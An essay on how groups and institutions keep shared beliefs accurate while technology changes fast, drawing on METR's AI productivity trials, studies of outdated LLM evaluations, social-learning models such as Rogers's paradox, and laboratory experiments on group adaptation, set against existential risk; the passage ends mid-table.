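# Collective reasoning under fast technological change, and its bearing on existential risk

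## What the question asks

Collective reasoning is how people gather evidence, form shared beliefs and correct them through groups and institutions. Laboratories, courts, newsrooms, ministries and online forums all take part. Researchers in several fields ask whether this process can keep beliefs accurate and consistent while technology changes quickly, and whether its failures could contribute to a catastrophe from which humanity would not recover.

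The effect of AI on programmers is a small, well-documented case. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, July 2025) reported a trial run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers worked through 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided for nearly every task whether they could use AI tools. With AI, the tasks took 19% longer (plausible range 2% to 39%). So there was good reason to believe that AI slowed such programmers down, though Becker and colleagues warned that this might not hold for later models.

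By February 2026 that result was probably out of date. METR (2026) had started a second trial with newer tools, in which ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI and 47 newcomers took 4% less. Both uncertainty ranges include zero, and METR called the data "very weak evidence" for the size of any change. The trial had also become less reliable. Some programmers would not join because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they were holding back tasks for the same reason. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so METR thinks the true speed-up is likely larger than the measured one.

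The older result stayed in use. *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* ("AI coding lowers developers' efficiency by 19%", 2026), a July item on the Chinese news portal Sina, presented the first trial without mentioning the second. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an August review, cited the second trial but reported that it had left the estimate for the original group "essentially unchanged".

### Five stages

People observe a fact, share it, check it, agree on it and act on it. Delays can occur at any of these stages, and reducing the delay at one may not reduce it at the others.

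METR's second trial had trouble at the first stage, observing, because it was running out of the people it needed for comparison. Sharing matters because most of what anyone believes about a technology is social information, meaning what they learn from the choices, statements or successes of others rather than from their own observation. Sina's readers could learn the result only in this way.

When other parts of a process speed up, work tends to pile up at the checking step. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 300 million work events at 718 firms and found that AI coding tools raised programmers' productivity more than they raised the firms' software output. With AI agents, which carry out longer tasks on their own, the obstacle was code review, in which colleagues inspect a change before accepting it. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more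 of the work back. Software firms are not scientific communities, but any process with a checking step can be delayed in this way.

Agreeing on a discovery can take much longer than making it. An essay on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence gives the example of Svante Arrhenius, who estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet. Something like a scientific consensus came about eighty years later. Part of such a delay is deliberate, because scientists accept only certain kinds of evidence, much as courts exclude hearsay. This rule keeps out many bad ideas and a few good ones. People can also agree too easily through conformity, the tendency to adopt a choice because the majority has made it. Acting on an agreement then takes more time, especially in legislatures and regulatory agencies.

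Finding out which stage of research is slow should come before trying to fix one. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications that evaluated large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Many of the journal articles appeared after the developer had released a successor to the newest model they tested. For 80.6% of those with a usable history, the successor was already out on the day the journal received the manuscript, so faster peer review would have done little to keep them up to date.

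### Wrong, incoherent, late

People often run three complaints about collective beliefs together, and the METR case contains all of them.

Before the first trial, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Economists predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. After finishing the work, the programmers still thought AI had saved them 20%. Everyone agreed on the direction and everyone had it wrong. These groups had coherence, the property of a group whose stated beliefs do not contradict one another, and it did not help them. (Formal measures of coherence exist, and they too are silent on whether the beliefs are true.)

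By August 2026 the public record had become inconsistent. METR's central estimate for the returning programmers had moved from 19% slower to 18% faster, but a review described it as essentially unchanged. The ranges around the two estimates overlap between 2% and 9% slower, so the data do not strictly rule out that nothing changed. The review's description is still an odd summary of that shift, and a reader who trusted both the estimates and the review would have held conflicting beliefs.

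Sina's item was out of date, not invented or inconsistent. Lag is the time between a change in the world and the matching change in a group's beliefs or actions. A late belief differs from a plain mistake because it was once right. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) stresses this difference. It compares the models tested in thousands of published evaluations with the best model available to the public at the time of testing. In the median paper, the tested model was 10.45 points behind on an index of capability, about a third more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the lag was growing by about four points a year. But the paper cautions that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth", because nobody knows which results would change if someone repeated the test with a newer model.

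Outdated findings become wrong mostly because they are worded too broadly. "AI fails at diagnosis" can become false when newer models are released, even if it is still true that a particular model, with particular settings, failed at diagnosis in 2024. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI in general.

A wrong belief can also become accurate because circumstances change. In 2025, the programmers wrongly believed that AI saved them 20% of their time. A few months later, that figure was close to METR's central estimate for the returning group. The tools had changed, and the programmers had not needed to learn anything. One accurate belief at one moment is therefore poor evidence that a group reasons well.

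### What keeping pace means

When the truth keeps changing, a group's tracking error is the distance between what it believes now and what is true now. The group keeps pace if this error stays below some fixed limit for as long as the change goes on, even if it never reaches zero.

As a first approximation, when the truth moves steadily in one direction,

tracking error ≈ speed of change × lag.

Suppose a technology gains ten points a year on some scale and public belief runs eighteen months behind. The public is then always fifteen points off, which may be tolerable. If the technology speeds up to twenty points a year and the lag stays the same, the error doubles to thirty points, so institutions can fall further behind even when they work as fast as before.

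Medical researchers are switching to newer large language models, but too slowly to keep their lag from growing. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) covers 5,775 studies and measures the time between the release of the newest model family a study names and the study's publication. This lag would grow by one quarter of a year every quarter if researchers never switched models, but it grew by about 0.3 quarters. The average lag had reached 6.08 quarters by the second quarter of 2026, compared with a projected 10.92 if the mix of model families had stayed as it was in 2023.

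Even a steady lag might not be enough. In Gabashvili's wider sample, the median age of the tested models more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, then dipped slightly in 2026. But among the 2026 publications whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after that successor. The delay had roughly levelled off in days, but not in generations of technology. Both studies establish how old the models were but not whether the findings still hold, so they are only indirect evidence about tracking error.

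A society can keep pace with a technology that few of its members understand, if those few notice the changes and decision-makers hear of them in time and believe them. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) describes a similar ability in a school of fish, which can follow a temperature gradient that no single fish can sense, because each fish adjusts to its neighbours.

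### Knowing, cooperating and wanting

A group can reason well and still reach a bad outcome. Yang and Sandberg observe that researchers who study human groups in connection with global risks usually treat the difficulty as one of coordination, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two players know everything relevant but fail to cooperate, because each does better by betraying the other, and both end up worse off. Yang and Sandberg focus instead on collective intelligence, which they define as processing scattered information effectively to reach common goals.

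The words "common goals" exclude a further case, in which people agree on the facts and could keep a bargain but want different things. Two citizens may accept the same forecast of how automation will affect wages and still vote for opposite policies, because one cares more about cheap goods and the other about secure work.

A rough way to separate these cases is to ask whether the problem would go away if everyone involved held the same accurate beliefs. If so, the problem is a failure to know. Otherwise, better evidence alone will not solve it. Real disputes rarely divide this neatly, because a conflict of interests can cause a failure to know. A company or government that gains from inaction, for example, has a motive to keep others uncertain.

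### Cultural lag, power and wisdom

In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn used the term "cultural lag" for society's delay in adapting to its own inventions. He argued that machines and materials change first, and that the laws, customs and institutions that have to fit them change later. One of his examples was compensation for injured workers. Machinery had made industrial accidents common decades before American states began to pass lasting compensation laws around 1910. Ogburn's lag is broader than a lag in belief, because a law may come late through ignorance, deadlock, or resistance from those who profit from the delay.

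In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler shifted attention from institutions to people, describing the disorientation of individuals who meet too much change in too short a time. He held that the rate of change has effects of its own, whatever its direction. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) that humanity had grown powerful without growing equally wise. The philosopher Toby Ord built on this comparison in *The Precipice* (2020), which dates the start of the dangerous period to the first atomic test in 1945. Power can be measured, for example by explosive yield, but people don't agree on how to measure wisdom, which includes patience and good values as well as knowledge. Whether shared beliefs keep up with the facts is a narrower question, and researchers can at least partly measure it.

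Results on one exam give a sense of how fast the technology itself is changing. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gathered 2,500 very hard questions from nearly a thousand experts, in subjects from mathematics to Biblical Hebrew. The best score on the full set in their paper of early 2025 was 8%. Later models have scored far higher, though some used tools, which makes the comparison uneven. The starting point was also low partly by design, because Phan and colleagues had removed questions that the models of the time could answer. They cautioned that a high score would not by itself show an ability to do independent research. But by November 2026 Anthropic had reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), that its new models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and, in 30 hours, put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem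 into a form that a computer can check. That announcement came less than two years after the exam paper, while the average medical study of mid-2026 concerned models about a year and a half old.

### Catastrophe, and three answers

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A collapse from which civilisation later recovers would not count. A risk factor is a condition that makes existential catastrophes more likely without directly causing one. Ord's example is war between great powers, which need not kill everyone but would make several other dangers worse. Yang and Sandberg describe weak collective decision-making in similar terms, comparing a society to a tightrope walker. Many things could tip the walker over, such as a gust of wind or a shake of the body, and a balancing pole helps against all of them. Whether poor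 collective reasoning is a risk factor, and how large a one, is in dispute.

People give three broad answers to the question. The first is that institutions will adapt as they always have. The compensation laws did arrive, and medical researchers do move to newer models. AI may even speed up this adaptation. The Planned Obsolescence essay warns that science's cautious norms could prove deadly in the case of AI, but it also suggests that scientific consensus "could be dragged along at the speed of AI".

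On the second view, institutions lag but recover. Their tracking error grows while change is fast and shrinks once change slows or reforms take effect. How much the lag matters depends on what happens before they recover and whether anyone can undo it.

The third answer is that collective reasoning breaks down. Breakdown here means a failure worse than lag, in which a group does worse than its members would separately, or stays confused after change has slowed. Some proposed causes involve AI itself. People who hand mental tasks to a tool (cognitive offloading) might lose the skills they need to check it. If many people consult the same few systems, the range of ideas or methods in a population could narrow (homogenisation). The extreme case is knowledge collapse, in which shared public knowledge falls to a low level and does not recover without help.

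While change stays fast, the second and third answers can be hard to tell apart, since both predict large errors. An observer can distinguish them when change slows, or by comparing a group with its members working alone.

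## How a group follows a truth that keeps changing

When a technology improves by ten points every year, people can correct an old measurement by adding the trend. Unpredictable change is harder to follow because nobody knows which way to correct. Economists, engineers and anthropologists have built mathematical models of this case. In some models groups do much better than individuals, and in others they gain nothing.

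### One observer

Suppose a quantity moves up or down by a random amount each period, and the variance of these moves (their average squared size) is q. An observer measures the quantity once per period, with a random error of variance r. The observer then has a noisy new measurement and an old estimate that has become less accurate because the quantity has moved. The best estimate is a weighted average of the two, with more weight on the more reliable one. Engineers call this method the Kalman filter.

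Let P be the variance of the observer's error just after a measurement. One period of drift raises it to P + q. Averaging in a new measurement with the best weights lowers it to (P + q) × r / (P + q + r). After enough periods the rise and the fall cancel out, so this last expression equals P. Solving for P gives

P = (−q + √(q² + 4qr)) / 2.

While the quantity keeps changing, the observer's error never reaches zero, however many measurements the observer makes. The best weight for the newest measurement is P/r, where P is the error variance of the updated estimate and r is the error variance of a measurement. With r = 100, that weight is about 10% when the variance of the quantity's change between measurements, q, is 1, and 39% when q is 25. The faster the quantity changes, the less weight the observer should give to older measurements.

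### Twenty-five people, five steps late

The numbers in this example are illustrative. One person's measurements have r = 100. If 25 people with independent errors average theirs, r falls to 4. *Online Learning of Dynamic Parameters in Social Networks* (Shahrampour, Rakhlin and Jadbabaie, 2013) uses essentially the same formula, with r divided by the number of people, for the best a network could do by pooling everything at once.

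Real groups need time to collect evidence, check it and agree on an answer. If the answer comes out five steps late, the quantity has moved five more times by then, which adds 5q to the variance of the error.

| Drift per step (q) | One person alone | Group answer, 5 steps late | Late answer, updated with one's own later measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| 2.5 | 14.6 | 14.7 | 10.9 |
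| 25 | 39.0 | 128.5 | 38.7 |

When the quantity drifts slowly, the group tracks it more accurately than a single person does, despite the group's delay. The two are about equally accurate near q = 2.5. At q = 25 the group's error variance is more than three times that of a single person, although its members measure and calculate as well as before. To beat one person, the group could take up to seven steps to deliver its answer at q = 1, but no more than one at q = 25.

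If everyone at q = 25 adopts the late answer, the group does worse than its members would separately, which is breakdown and not just lag. The last column of the table shows an easy way to avoid this. Each person can treat the group's answer as a dated starting point and update it with their own five later measurements. People who do this never do worse than they would alone, though at q = 25 they gain almost nothing from the group. The remedy works only if the answer is dated and people have their own measurements. Most people who read about AI have no laboratory or trial to consult, so they cannot update a late finding themselves.

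The example also depends on the 25 people making independent errors. If the errors of every pair of people have a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because they use the same instruments, averaging reduces r to about 23 instead of 4. The late group's error variance at q = 1 is then 9.3, barely below the lone observer's 9.5.

### Why confidence slows correction

Some truths stay the same for a long time and then switch. For example, a group might be trying to decide whether a tool speeds up a certain kind of work or slows it down. Its members keep a running score (mathematically, the logarithm of the odds), adding one point for each piece of evidence that the tool speeds up the work and subtracting one for each piece of evidence that the tool slows it down. After 200 steps of evidence that the tool speeds up the work, the score is about 200. If the truth then switches, the group needs about 200 steps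 of equally strong evidence to get back to zero, and it holds the wrong belief all that time.

Bordignon, Matta and Sayed (2020), in *Adaptive Social Learning*, found that under the standard algorithms for learning in networks, agents take about as long to drop an outdated opinion as it had stayed true. In one simulation, ten connected agents received data on whether the weather would be sunny, cloudy or rainy, and the truth changed from sunny to rainy at step 200. The agents' beliefs began to move only around step 350, first settled on "cloudy", which was never true, and reached "rainy" around step 550. Recovery took longer than the 200 steps this rule would predict because the rule holds for two options with equally strong evidence, and the simulation had three options.

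Their remedy is to discount old evidence. At every step the agents shrink the existing score by a fraction δ before they add the new evidence. The number of steps needed to reverse an opinion becomes

log 2 / log(1/(1 − δ)),

which is 13.5 for δ = 5%. After 14 steps, less than half of the total weight still lies on evidence from before the switch (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49). It hardly matters whether the old opinion had been true for 200 steps or 2,000, since discounting puts a ceiling on the score.

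Agents who discount also keep making mistakes, even in a stable world, because they always rely on limited recent evidence, which is sometimes misleading. In such a world, a group that adds up all its evidence becomes ever more certain of the truth. Bordignon and colleagues proved that the chance of error falls exponentially as δ gets smaller. Very roughly, halving δ doubles the time needed to adapt and squares the error rate, so an error rate of one in a hundred becomes one in ten thousand.

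If N members of a group have equally good and independent data, the exponent that governs the error rate is N times as large as it is for one member. A large group can therefore discount old evidence faster than an individual without making more mistakes.

These results assume that the agents know how likely each observation is under each option, and that they honestly share their full degrees of belief. The results also depend on a sensible choice of δ, which differs by subject. A chemist has no reason to discount a boiling point carefully measured in 1950. But a reviewer who gives equal weight to every chatbot evaluation since 2023 makes a mistake, because the early studies concern systems that few people still use. People often remember a conclusion but not when they learned it, so they cannot discount it by age.

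### Learning from other people's conclusions

People usually see each other's conclusions rather than the measurements behind them. These conclusions mix new evidence with older opinions, including some that the people hearing them may have passed on earlier.

*Social Learning in a Changing World* (Frongillo, Schoenebeck and Tamuz, 2017) studies a group that follows a drifting quantity. In every period, each member takes a new measurement and sees the others' estimates from the period before. Each member could weight these to make their own next estimate as accurate as possible, or they could all follow a fixed rule.

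With q = r = 1 and a very large group in which everyone sees everyone, the error variance is 0.555 if each member chooses weights only for their own accuracy. The best fixed rule that gives equal weight to all the others' estimates lowers it to 0.550. Every member is better off under the rule because members choosing for themselves rely too much on others, giving their own measurement a weight of about 55% when 59% would be best for the group. Each measurement brings in new information that helps the others one period later, but members don't count that benefit when they choose their own weights.

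The gap between 0.555 and 0.550 is under 1%, and with two people it is smaller still (0.5858 against 0.5847), so individually sensible behaviour does little harm here. Even the selfish group does better than an ideal observer working alone, who would have 0.618.

Frongillo and colleagues also let each member carry one extra number from one period to the next, their best estimate of where the quantity was a period ago. Members can use it to separate the old opinion in each neighbour's conclusion from the new measurement. When everyone sees everyone, this gives the best accuracy that any weighting of the evidence could reach, about 0.500 in a large group. In that case, memory improves accuracy roughly ten times as much as replacing selfish choices with the fixed rule.

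In these models, every member knows how large everyone's errors are and how strongly those errors are correlated. A small panel of forecasters with years of recorded predictions might come close to knowing this, but strangers on a social network do not, and neither do experts in a new field who have no record yet.

### Many voices, one old error

In *Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment*, Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2019) explain why averaging many opinions can fail even when everyone reasons correctly. In their introductory example, many news outlets each combine a statement from the same well-informed source with their own reporting, and a reader follows all the outlets.

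Suppose the true value is 100, but the outlets' shared source reports 110. If every outlet gives half its weight to its own reporting and half to the source, the outlets' own errors average out and the reader gets 105. Adding more outlets does not help, because they all contain the same error from the source. Now suppose that half the outlets are careful and give their own reporting a weight of 80%, while the other half give it 40%. The careful group averages 102 and the other group 106. A reader who knows these weights can compute 1.5 × 102 − 0.5 × 106 = 100, the true value. The less careful outlets are useful because they contain more of the shared error, which the reader can subtract. Dasaratha and colleagues call this anti-imitation.

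When the truth changes, past estimates act like a faulty source. Everyone's estimate from yesterday rests partly on the day before, so all the estimates share an error about what has changed since. In one case they analyse, each person's signals have an error variance of 2, the drift has a variance of 1, and the quantity tends slightly back towards its average. An ideal observer working alone would have an error variance of about 0.94, while someone who knew yesterday's value exactly would have 0.67. If all signals are equally good, members of an unlimited group would have about 0.82 by their equations, which is less than half of the possible improvement over working alone.

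If people have signals of different quality and understand the correlations, a large enough group can get arbitrarily close to 0.67. So giving everyone better information can make the group less accurate if it also makes their information alike, and giving one member worse signals can help all the others.

Dasaratha and colleagues tested whether this depends on enormous groups by running the calculation on the real social networks of 43 villages in rural India, which averaged 212 people and 19 contacts per person. They simulated the signals in two versions. In the first, everyone's signals had variance 2. In the second, the 8% of people without electricity received worse signals, with variance 5. In the vast majority of villages, the median person with electricity made better estimates in the second version, even though their own signals still had variance 2.

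I don't think this is a general argument for mixing good and bad information. In groups of a few hundred, small differences in quality bring only small gains, and people have to do the subtraction to get them. The same paper proves that naive learners, who treat every neighbour's estimate as a new, independent observation, always fall short of the benchmark, as does anyone who only averages and never subtracts. For example, a reader is naive in this sense if they count a hundred news items repeating METR's 2025 figure as a hundred findings. In experiments, some people correct for such repetition and others do not.

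### Networks and the speed of growth

Shahrampour and colleagues asked how fast a quantity can change before a network loses track of it completely. In their model, the quantity is multiplied by a growth factor a in each period and also receives a random push. People average their neighbours' estimates, correct them towards a new measurement, and multiply by a. Their errors stay within limits only if

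|a| < 2 / (1 − λ).

Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the network's matrix of weights, and it lies between −1 and 1. It approaches −1 when people give little weight to their own earlier estimates and two camps keep adopting each other's views, so that errors swing back and forth instead of dying out. If everyone weighs everyone equally, λ is 0 and the network can follow any quantity that less than doubles per period. At λ = −0.5, the limit is growth of one third per period.

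This limit applies to growth that feeds on itself. For the plain random drift in the earlier examples, a equals 1 and every network in the model passes the test. The network's structure then affects only the size of the error, sometimes only slightly. With q = r = 1 and the same measure of error as before, a very large network in which everyone hears everyone has an error of 0.55. Large star-shaped and ring-shaped networks have an error of 0.62, no better than an ideal observer alone, because the weight on each link in these examples shrinks as the network grows.

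Sharing measurements helps more than adding links. If members of the large, fully connected network share their new measurements as well as their opinions, they can remove almost all of the error except that caused by the truth's latest random move. Scientists who publish their data do something similar, though with a delay.

The model assumes that everyone knows the growth factor. That may be reasonable for compound interest, but experts disagree about the growth rate of a new technology, and the rate may change.

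### Rogers's paradox

So far everyone has taken measurements. Measuring takes time and money, and copying often takes neither, so some people will stop measuring. The anthropologist Alan Rogers examined what happens then in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988). He modelled an imaginary animal, the "snerdwump", that lives in a changing environment. Some snerdwumps put effort into finding out for themselves which behaviour suits the environment. The others copy a random member of the previous generation, which takes no effort.

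When copiers are rare, they do very well, because nearly everyone they copy has recently checked the environment. They get current information without the effort of checking for themselves. As copying spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, and their information gets older. If everyone copied, nobody would check the environment. Natural selection therefore increases the number of copiers until they do only as well as individual learners. How well individual learners do doesn't depend on what others do, so at this equilibrium the whole population does no better than it would without copying.

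The calculation is short. Let p be the share of copiers and u the chance per generation that the environment is reshuffled at random. The right behaviour brings a benefit b. The chance that a copied behaviour goes back to someone who checked the environment t generations ago is p^(t−1) × (1 − p), and the chance of no reshuffle since then is (1 − u)^t. Adding up over all values of t gives the copiers' average benefit:

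b(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u)).

If individual learning reduces the learner's payoff by half of b, and u is 10%, the two payoffs are equal when 89% of the population are copiers.

Rogers was concerned with survival, but his result is worse for a group that wants to know the truth. In this example, individual learners are always right because they make the effort to find out, while copiers are right only 75% of the time. Copying saves effort, but it lowers the population's overall accuracy from 100% to about 78%.

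Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, added an AI system to the model. They simulated 1,000 people in a world that has a 1% chance of changing at each step. People can learn for themselves, copy another person, or ask the AI, which takes no effort. The AI is right as often as the population was in the previous step. In the long run, 58% of people had the right answer, the same share as when everyone learned for themselves. This share did not change when copying other people was made harder or less reliable, which made the AI look better by comparison.

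The simulated AI only returns what people already believe. A system that makes discoveries itself, like the models that solved open problems in black hole physics, is partly an individual learner, and the simulation does not include such a system. The result applies better to a chatbot that repeats its training data than to an AI that runs experiments.

### Ways out of the paradox

Rogers concluded that if human culture is useful, the reason must be something his model leaves out. Later researchers have proposed several possible reasons.

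The simplest strategy is to copy first and to learn for oneself only if the copied behaviour fails. Magnus Enquist and colleagues named this critical social learning in 2007 and showed that it beats both pure copying and pure individual learning. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, tested it in a simulated population of up to 6,400 individuals on a grid, where many learn only from their neighbours. The strategy could again resolve Rogers' paradox, although pure copying still won under some conditions. They also found a harsher version of the paradox, in which copying between neighbours can spread even while it pushes the average payoff below that of individual learners.

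Critical learners must be able to notice that a copied behaviour has failed. A cook finds out about a bad recipe at dinner, but a ministry that copies another country's AI policy may not find out for ten years that the policy has failed. Even quick feedback can mislead, as when programmers in METR's study finished their tasks and still wrongly believed that AI had saved them time. I think the optimistic results depend mostly on this condition, and it does not hold for many of the beliefs that matter for large risks.

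Copying also works better when people can see what is worth copying. *Why Copy Others?* (2010) describes a tournament between learning strategies in a changing simulated world. The winner, "discountmachine", learned almost entirely by copying and gave older information less weight, much as the discounting algorithm does. Copying worked because the simulated individuals usually performed the best behaviour they knew, so copiers tended to see behaviour that had already succeeded. People who copy opinions don't have this advantage, since anyone can state an opinion without having tested it.

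A third possibility is to reward people for being original. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* describes a problem similar to Rogers's. Averaging many opinions works only if people form them independently, and people who adopt the average are no longer independent. In its model, people gain from being listened to as well as from being right, and listeners prefer original views. Together these rewards keep opinions diverse. Scientists have a similar reward because they get credit for being first, while an office worker who repeats the common view usually loses nothing.

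### When change speeds up

Most of these models describe a group that has had time to adjust to a given speed of change. A group may have the most trouble following the truth just after that speed increases.

In the drift example, the best weight for a new measurement was about 10% at q = 1. If q rises to 25 and the lone observer keeps the old weight, their error variance settles at about 118, instead of the 39 they would get with the best weight for the new q. That is nearly as bad as the late group's 128.5, even though the lone observer has no delay from sharing or agreeing.

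Rogers's model behaves similarly. If the chance of a reshuffle doubles to 20% while 89% of the population are still copying, copiers are right only 65% of the time. Once the population has adjusted, the share of copiers falls to 75% and copiers are again right 75% of the time. The whole population is then right about 81% of the time, slightly more often than before the doubling, because more of its members now take the trouble to check for themselves.

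The theory doesn't cover how long the adjustment takes. Snerdwumps adjust by natural selection, over many generations. People can change their habits much faster, but not always in a helpful way. In the experiment reported in *Dynamic social learning in temporally and spatially variable environments*, participants looked up more of other people's choices just after a change, when those choices were most likely to be out of date.

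## Experiments on groups when the facts change

Psychologists study how real people adjust to change by letting them learn which option in a game gives the highest reward, then changing which option is best, usually without telling them when. Groups often do better than individuals before the change but lose that advantage afterward. How much of it they lose depends on what members can see of each other.

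### Better before the change, worse after it

*Decisions from Experience* (Lejarraga, Lejarraga and Gonzalez, 2014) compared 20 people working alone with 20 groups of three. Each person or group played six games of 100 rounds. In each round, they pressed one of two buttons and won or lost points. The screen then showed how many points each button would have given, so players could learn about a button without pressing it.

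In one game, pressing the first button won 10 points 90% of the time and lost 20 otherwise. The second button won or lost the same amounts, but won only 70% of the time. Between rounds 21 and 60, the first button's chance of winning fell step by step to 50%, which made it the worse choice from round 41 on. The players knew that the chances might change, but not when or in which games.

Before the change in which button was better, groups chose correctly 77% of the time and individuals 69%. Afterwards, groups chose correctly 45% of the time and individuals 53%. Whether the change was sudden or gradual made little difference. One of the six games did not show this pattern, and Lejarraga and colleagues had no explanation for it.

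Majority voting could account for the groups' early lead. If three people decide independently and each is right 69% of the time, their majority is right 77% of the time. But voting does not explain why the groups did worse later. At 53% each, the majority would be right about 55% of the time, ten points above what the groups managed. Similarly, when Lejarraga and colleagues simulated groups that followed a fixed voting rule, the simulated groups adapted sooner and further than the real ones in five of the six games.

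After the change, the real groups' choices shifted by 22 percentage points and those of individuals by 23, so it is slightly misleading to say that the groups adapted more slowly. The groups had been more committed to the old answer, so a similar shift left them further from the new one. They also switched buttons less often from round to round (19% of the time, against 26% for individuals). But the groups did worse after the change than the average person working alone, so this was a small breakdown as well as a lag.

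Groups sometimes adapt at least as well as individuals. In an earlier experiment that Lejarraga and colleagues describe, pairs of people chose between sites for oil drilling. When the best strategy changed, the pairs adapted as well as individuals, or better if they had started in the conditions that required the more complicated strategy.

### Conformity or memory

Lejarraga and colleagues suspected that the groups remembered old results too well. People who discuss a decision can remind each other of those results, which helps only while they still apply. In *Conformity and Group Performance*, Abofol, Erev and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2023) suspected conformity instead and tested both explanations with one of the six games.

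In this game, button A won 7 points 90% of the time and otherwise lost 5. Button B had the same payoffs but won only 70% of the time. After round 60, A's chance of winning dropped to 50%. On average, a player who gave every past round equal weight would have needed 60 more rounds to see B overtake A, and only 40 remained. Anyone who changed buttons in time had to give the early rounds less weight.

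The 240 participants were students. Thirty played alone, and another thirty played alone with a list of all past payoffs on the screen. The rest formed 60 groups of three, in which each member voted at a separate computer and the majority decided. In half of these groups, which Abofol and colleagues call the high-conformity groups, a member who voted against the majority lost two points and everyone in the majority gained one.

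| Correct choices | Rounds 1–60 | Rounds 61–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 63% | 54% |
| Individuals with a list of past payoffs | 70% | 60% |
| Low-conformity groups | 69% | 54% |
| High-conformity groups | 79% | 37% |

The high-conformity groups' performance fell furthest, and even at the end they chose correctly only about half the time. Their disadvantage shrank in the last ten rounds, so they might have caught up in a longer game. Their early lead over the low-conformity groups was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that conformity harms groups than that it helps them.

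Before the switch, the majority was usually right, but just after it, a member who disagreed with the other two was right more than 60% of the time. All three members had watched A do better for 60 rounds, so two votes for A mostly reflected the same outdated experience. A lone vote for B was more likely to come from someone who had noticed A's recent losses.

Members of low-conformity groups seem to have sensed that the majority had become a bad guide. After the change, being in the minority had less than half its earlier effect on whether they changed their vote. In high-conformity groups, the effect grew by about half.

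If good memory makes people slower to adapt, the individuals with a list of past payoffs should have adapted worse than those without one. They did slightly better before and after the switch, though the differences may be due to chance. This counts against the memory explanation but doesn't rule it out, because each of these conditions had only 30 people, and in an earlier study a memory aid made individuals less adaptive in five of ten decision problems.

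The high-conformity groups may also have known more than the 37% suggests. After the switch, B was worth 2.4 points more per round than A. But a member who voted for B when the other two voted for A ended up three points worse off than by joining them, and the group still got A. A member who knew that B was better could therefore sensibly vote for A, so part of the result may reflect a failure to cooperate rather than ignorance. Many workplaces also penalise dissent, so this mixture of causes is realistic, but votes cast under such a penalty are a poor measure of what people believe.

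### Improvements that nobody tries

In both experiments, people could see what the other button would have paid, but outside the laboratory people often can't see how the option they rejected would have turned out. For example, someone who gave up on chatbots after trying one in 2023 will not learn from their own experience that chatbots have improved.

*Social learning strategies regulate the wisdom and madness of interactive crowds* (Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland, 2019) reports an online experiment with 699 people. The participants chose among three slot machines for 70 rounds, alone or in groups of up to 27. They saw their own winnings and how many group members had picked each machine, but not what the others had won. From round 41 on, one of the poor machines paid more than the machine that had been best until then. The earlier best machine paid as well as before, so people who stayed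 with it could not tell from their own winnings that anything had changed.

When the machines were easy to tell apart, larger groups adapted better than smaller ones. When the task was moderately hard, larger groups were more likely to get stuck on the machine they had favoured earlier. In that version, groups were ahead of solitary players from round 9 to round 40, fell behind in rounds 42 to 45, and were ahead again only near the end. In the hardest version, group size made almost no difference.

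Toyokawa and colleagues trace this to the way people copied. Suppose six people choose one machine and four choose another. Someone who copies a random person picks the popular machine 60% of the time. By Toyokawa and colleagues' estimates of conformity, a copier would pick it about 66% of the time in the easy task and about 77% in the moderately hard one. People also gave more weight to others' choices in larger groups.

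A small group can escape a bad choice by luck, because only two out of three people need to try something else at the same moment, while a group of ten would need six. However, the evidence on group size is weakened because Toyokawa and colleagues did not randomly assign people to large or small groups. Group size depended partly on how many people turned up, and late sessions tended to be small.

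People can copy others more cautiously when they know what kind of change has happened. *Dynamic social learning in temporally and spatially variable environments* reports an experiment in which participants in groups of four chose which of four crops to plant. Sometimes a participant moved to a region where a different crop grew best, and at other times the best crop changed for everyone.

In the first five rounds after a move, 53% of group members planted the best crop. After a general change only 31% did, little more than the 25% expected from guessing. Participants sensibly relied less on other people after a general change than after a move, and they were less drawn to the majority's choice. The experimenters helped by reminding them whenever a change might have occurred.

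The difference matters for new technology. A person who moves to another country can learn a lot by copying the locals, who have had years to find out what works there. When a technology changes everywhere at once, there is no experienced group to copy.

### Seeing who is succeeding now

In the slot machine and crop experiments, participants saw what others chose but not how well it worked. *Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during dynamic resource tracking in humans* (Chirkov, Kurvers and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that missing information matters. Each of the 621 participants steered an astronaut through a virtual crater for 15 minutes, looking for a hidden, moving target.

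Players earned a maximum of 40 points per second at the centre of the target, and none if they were more than 40 metres from it. A perfect score would have been 36,000. A detector showed each player how many points per second they were earning. The target moved at either 40% or 80% of the players' speed.

Some people played alone and others in groups of five. In one version, group members saw only where the others were. In another, a coloured beam above each player's astronaut showed how well that player was currently doing. In a third, players could switch on their own beam, losing one point per second. The table shows how many more or fewer points group members scored than solitary players, with 90% intervals.

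| What group members saw | Slow target | Fast target |
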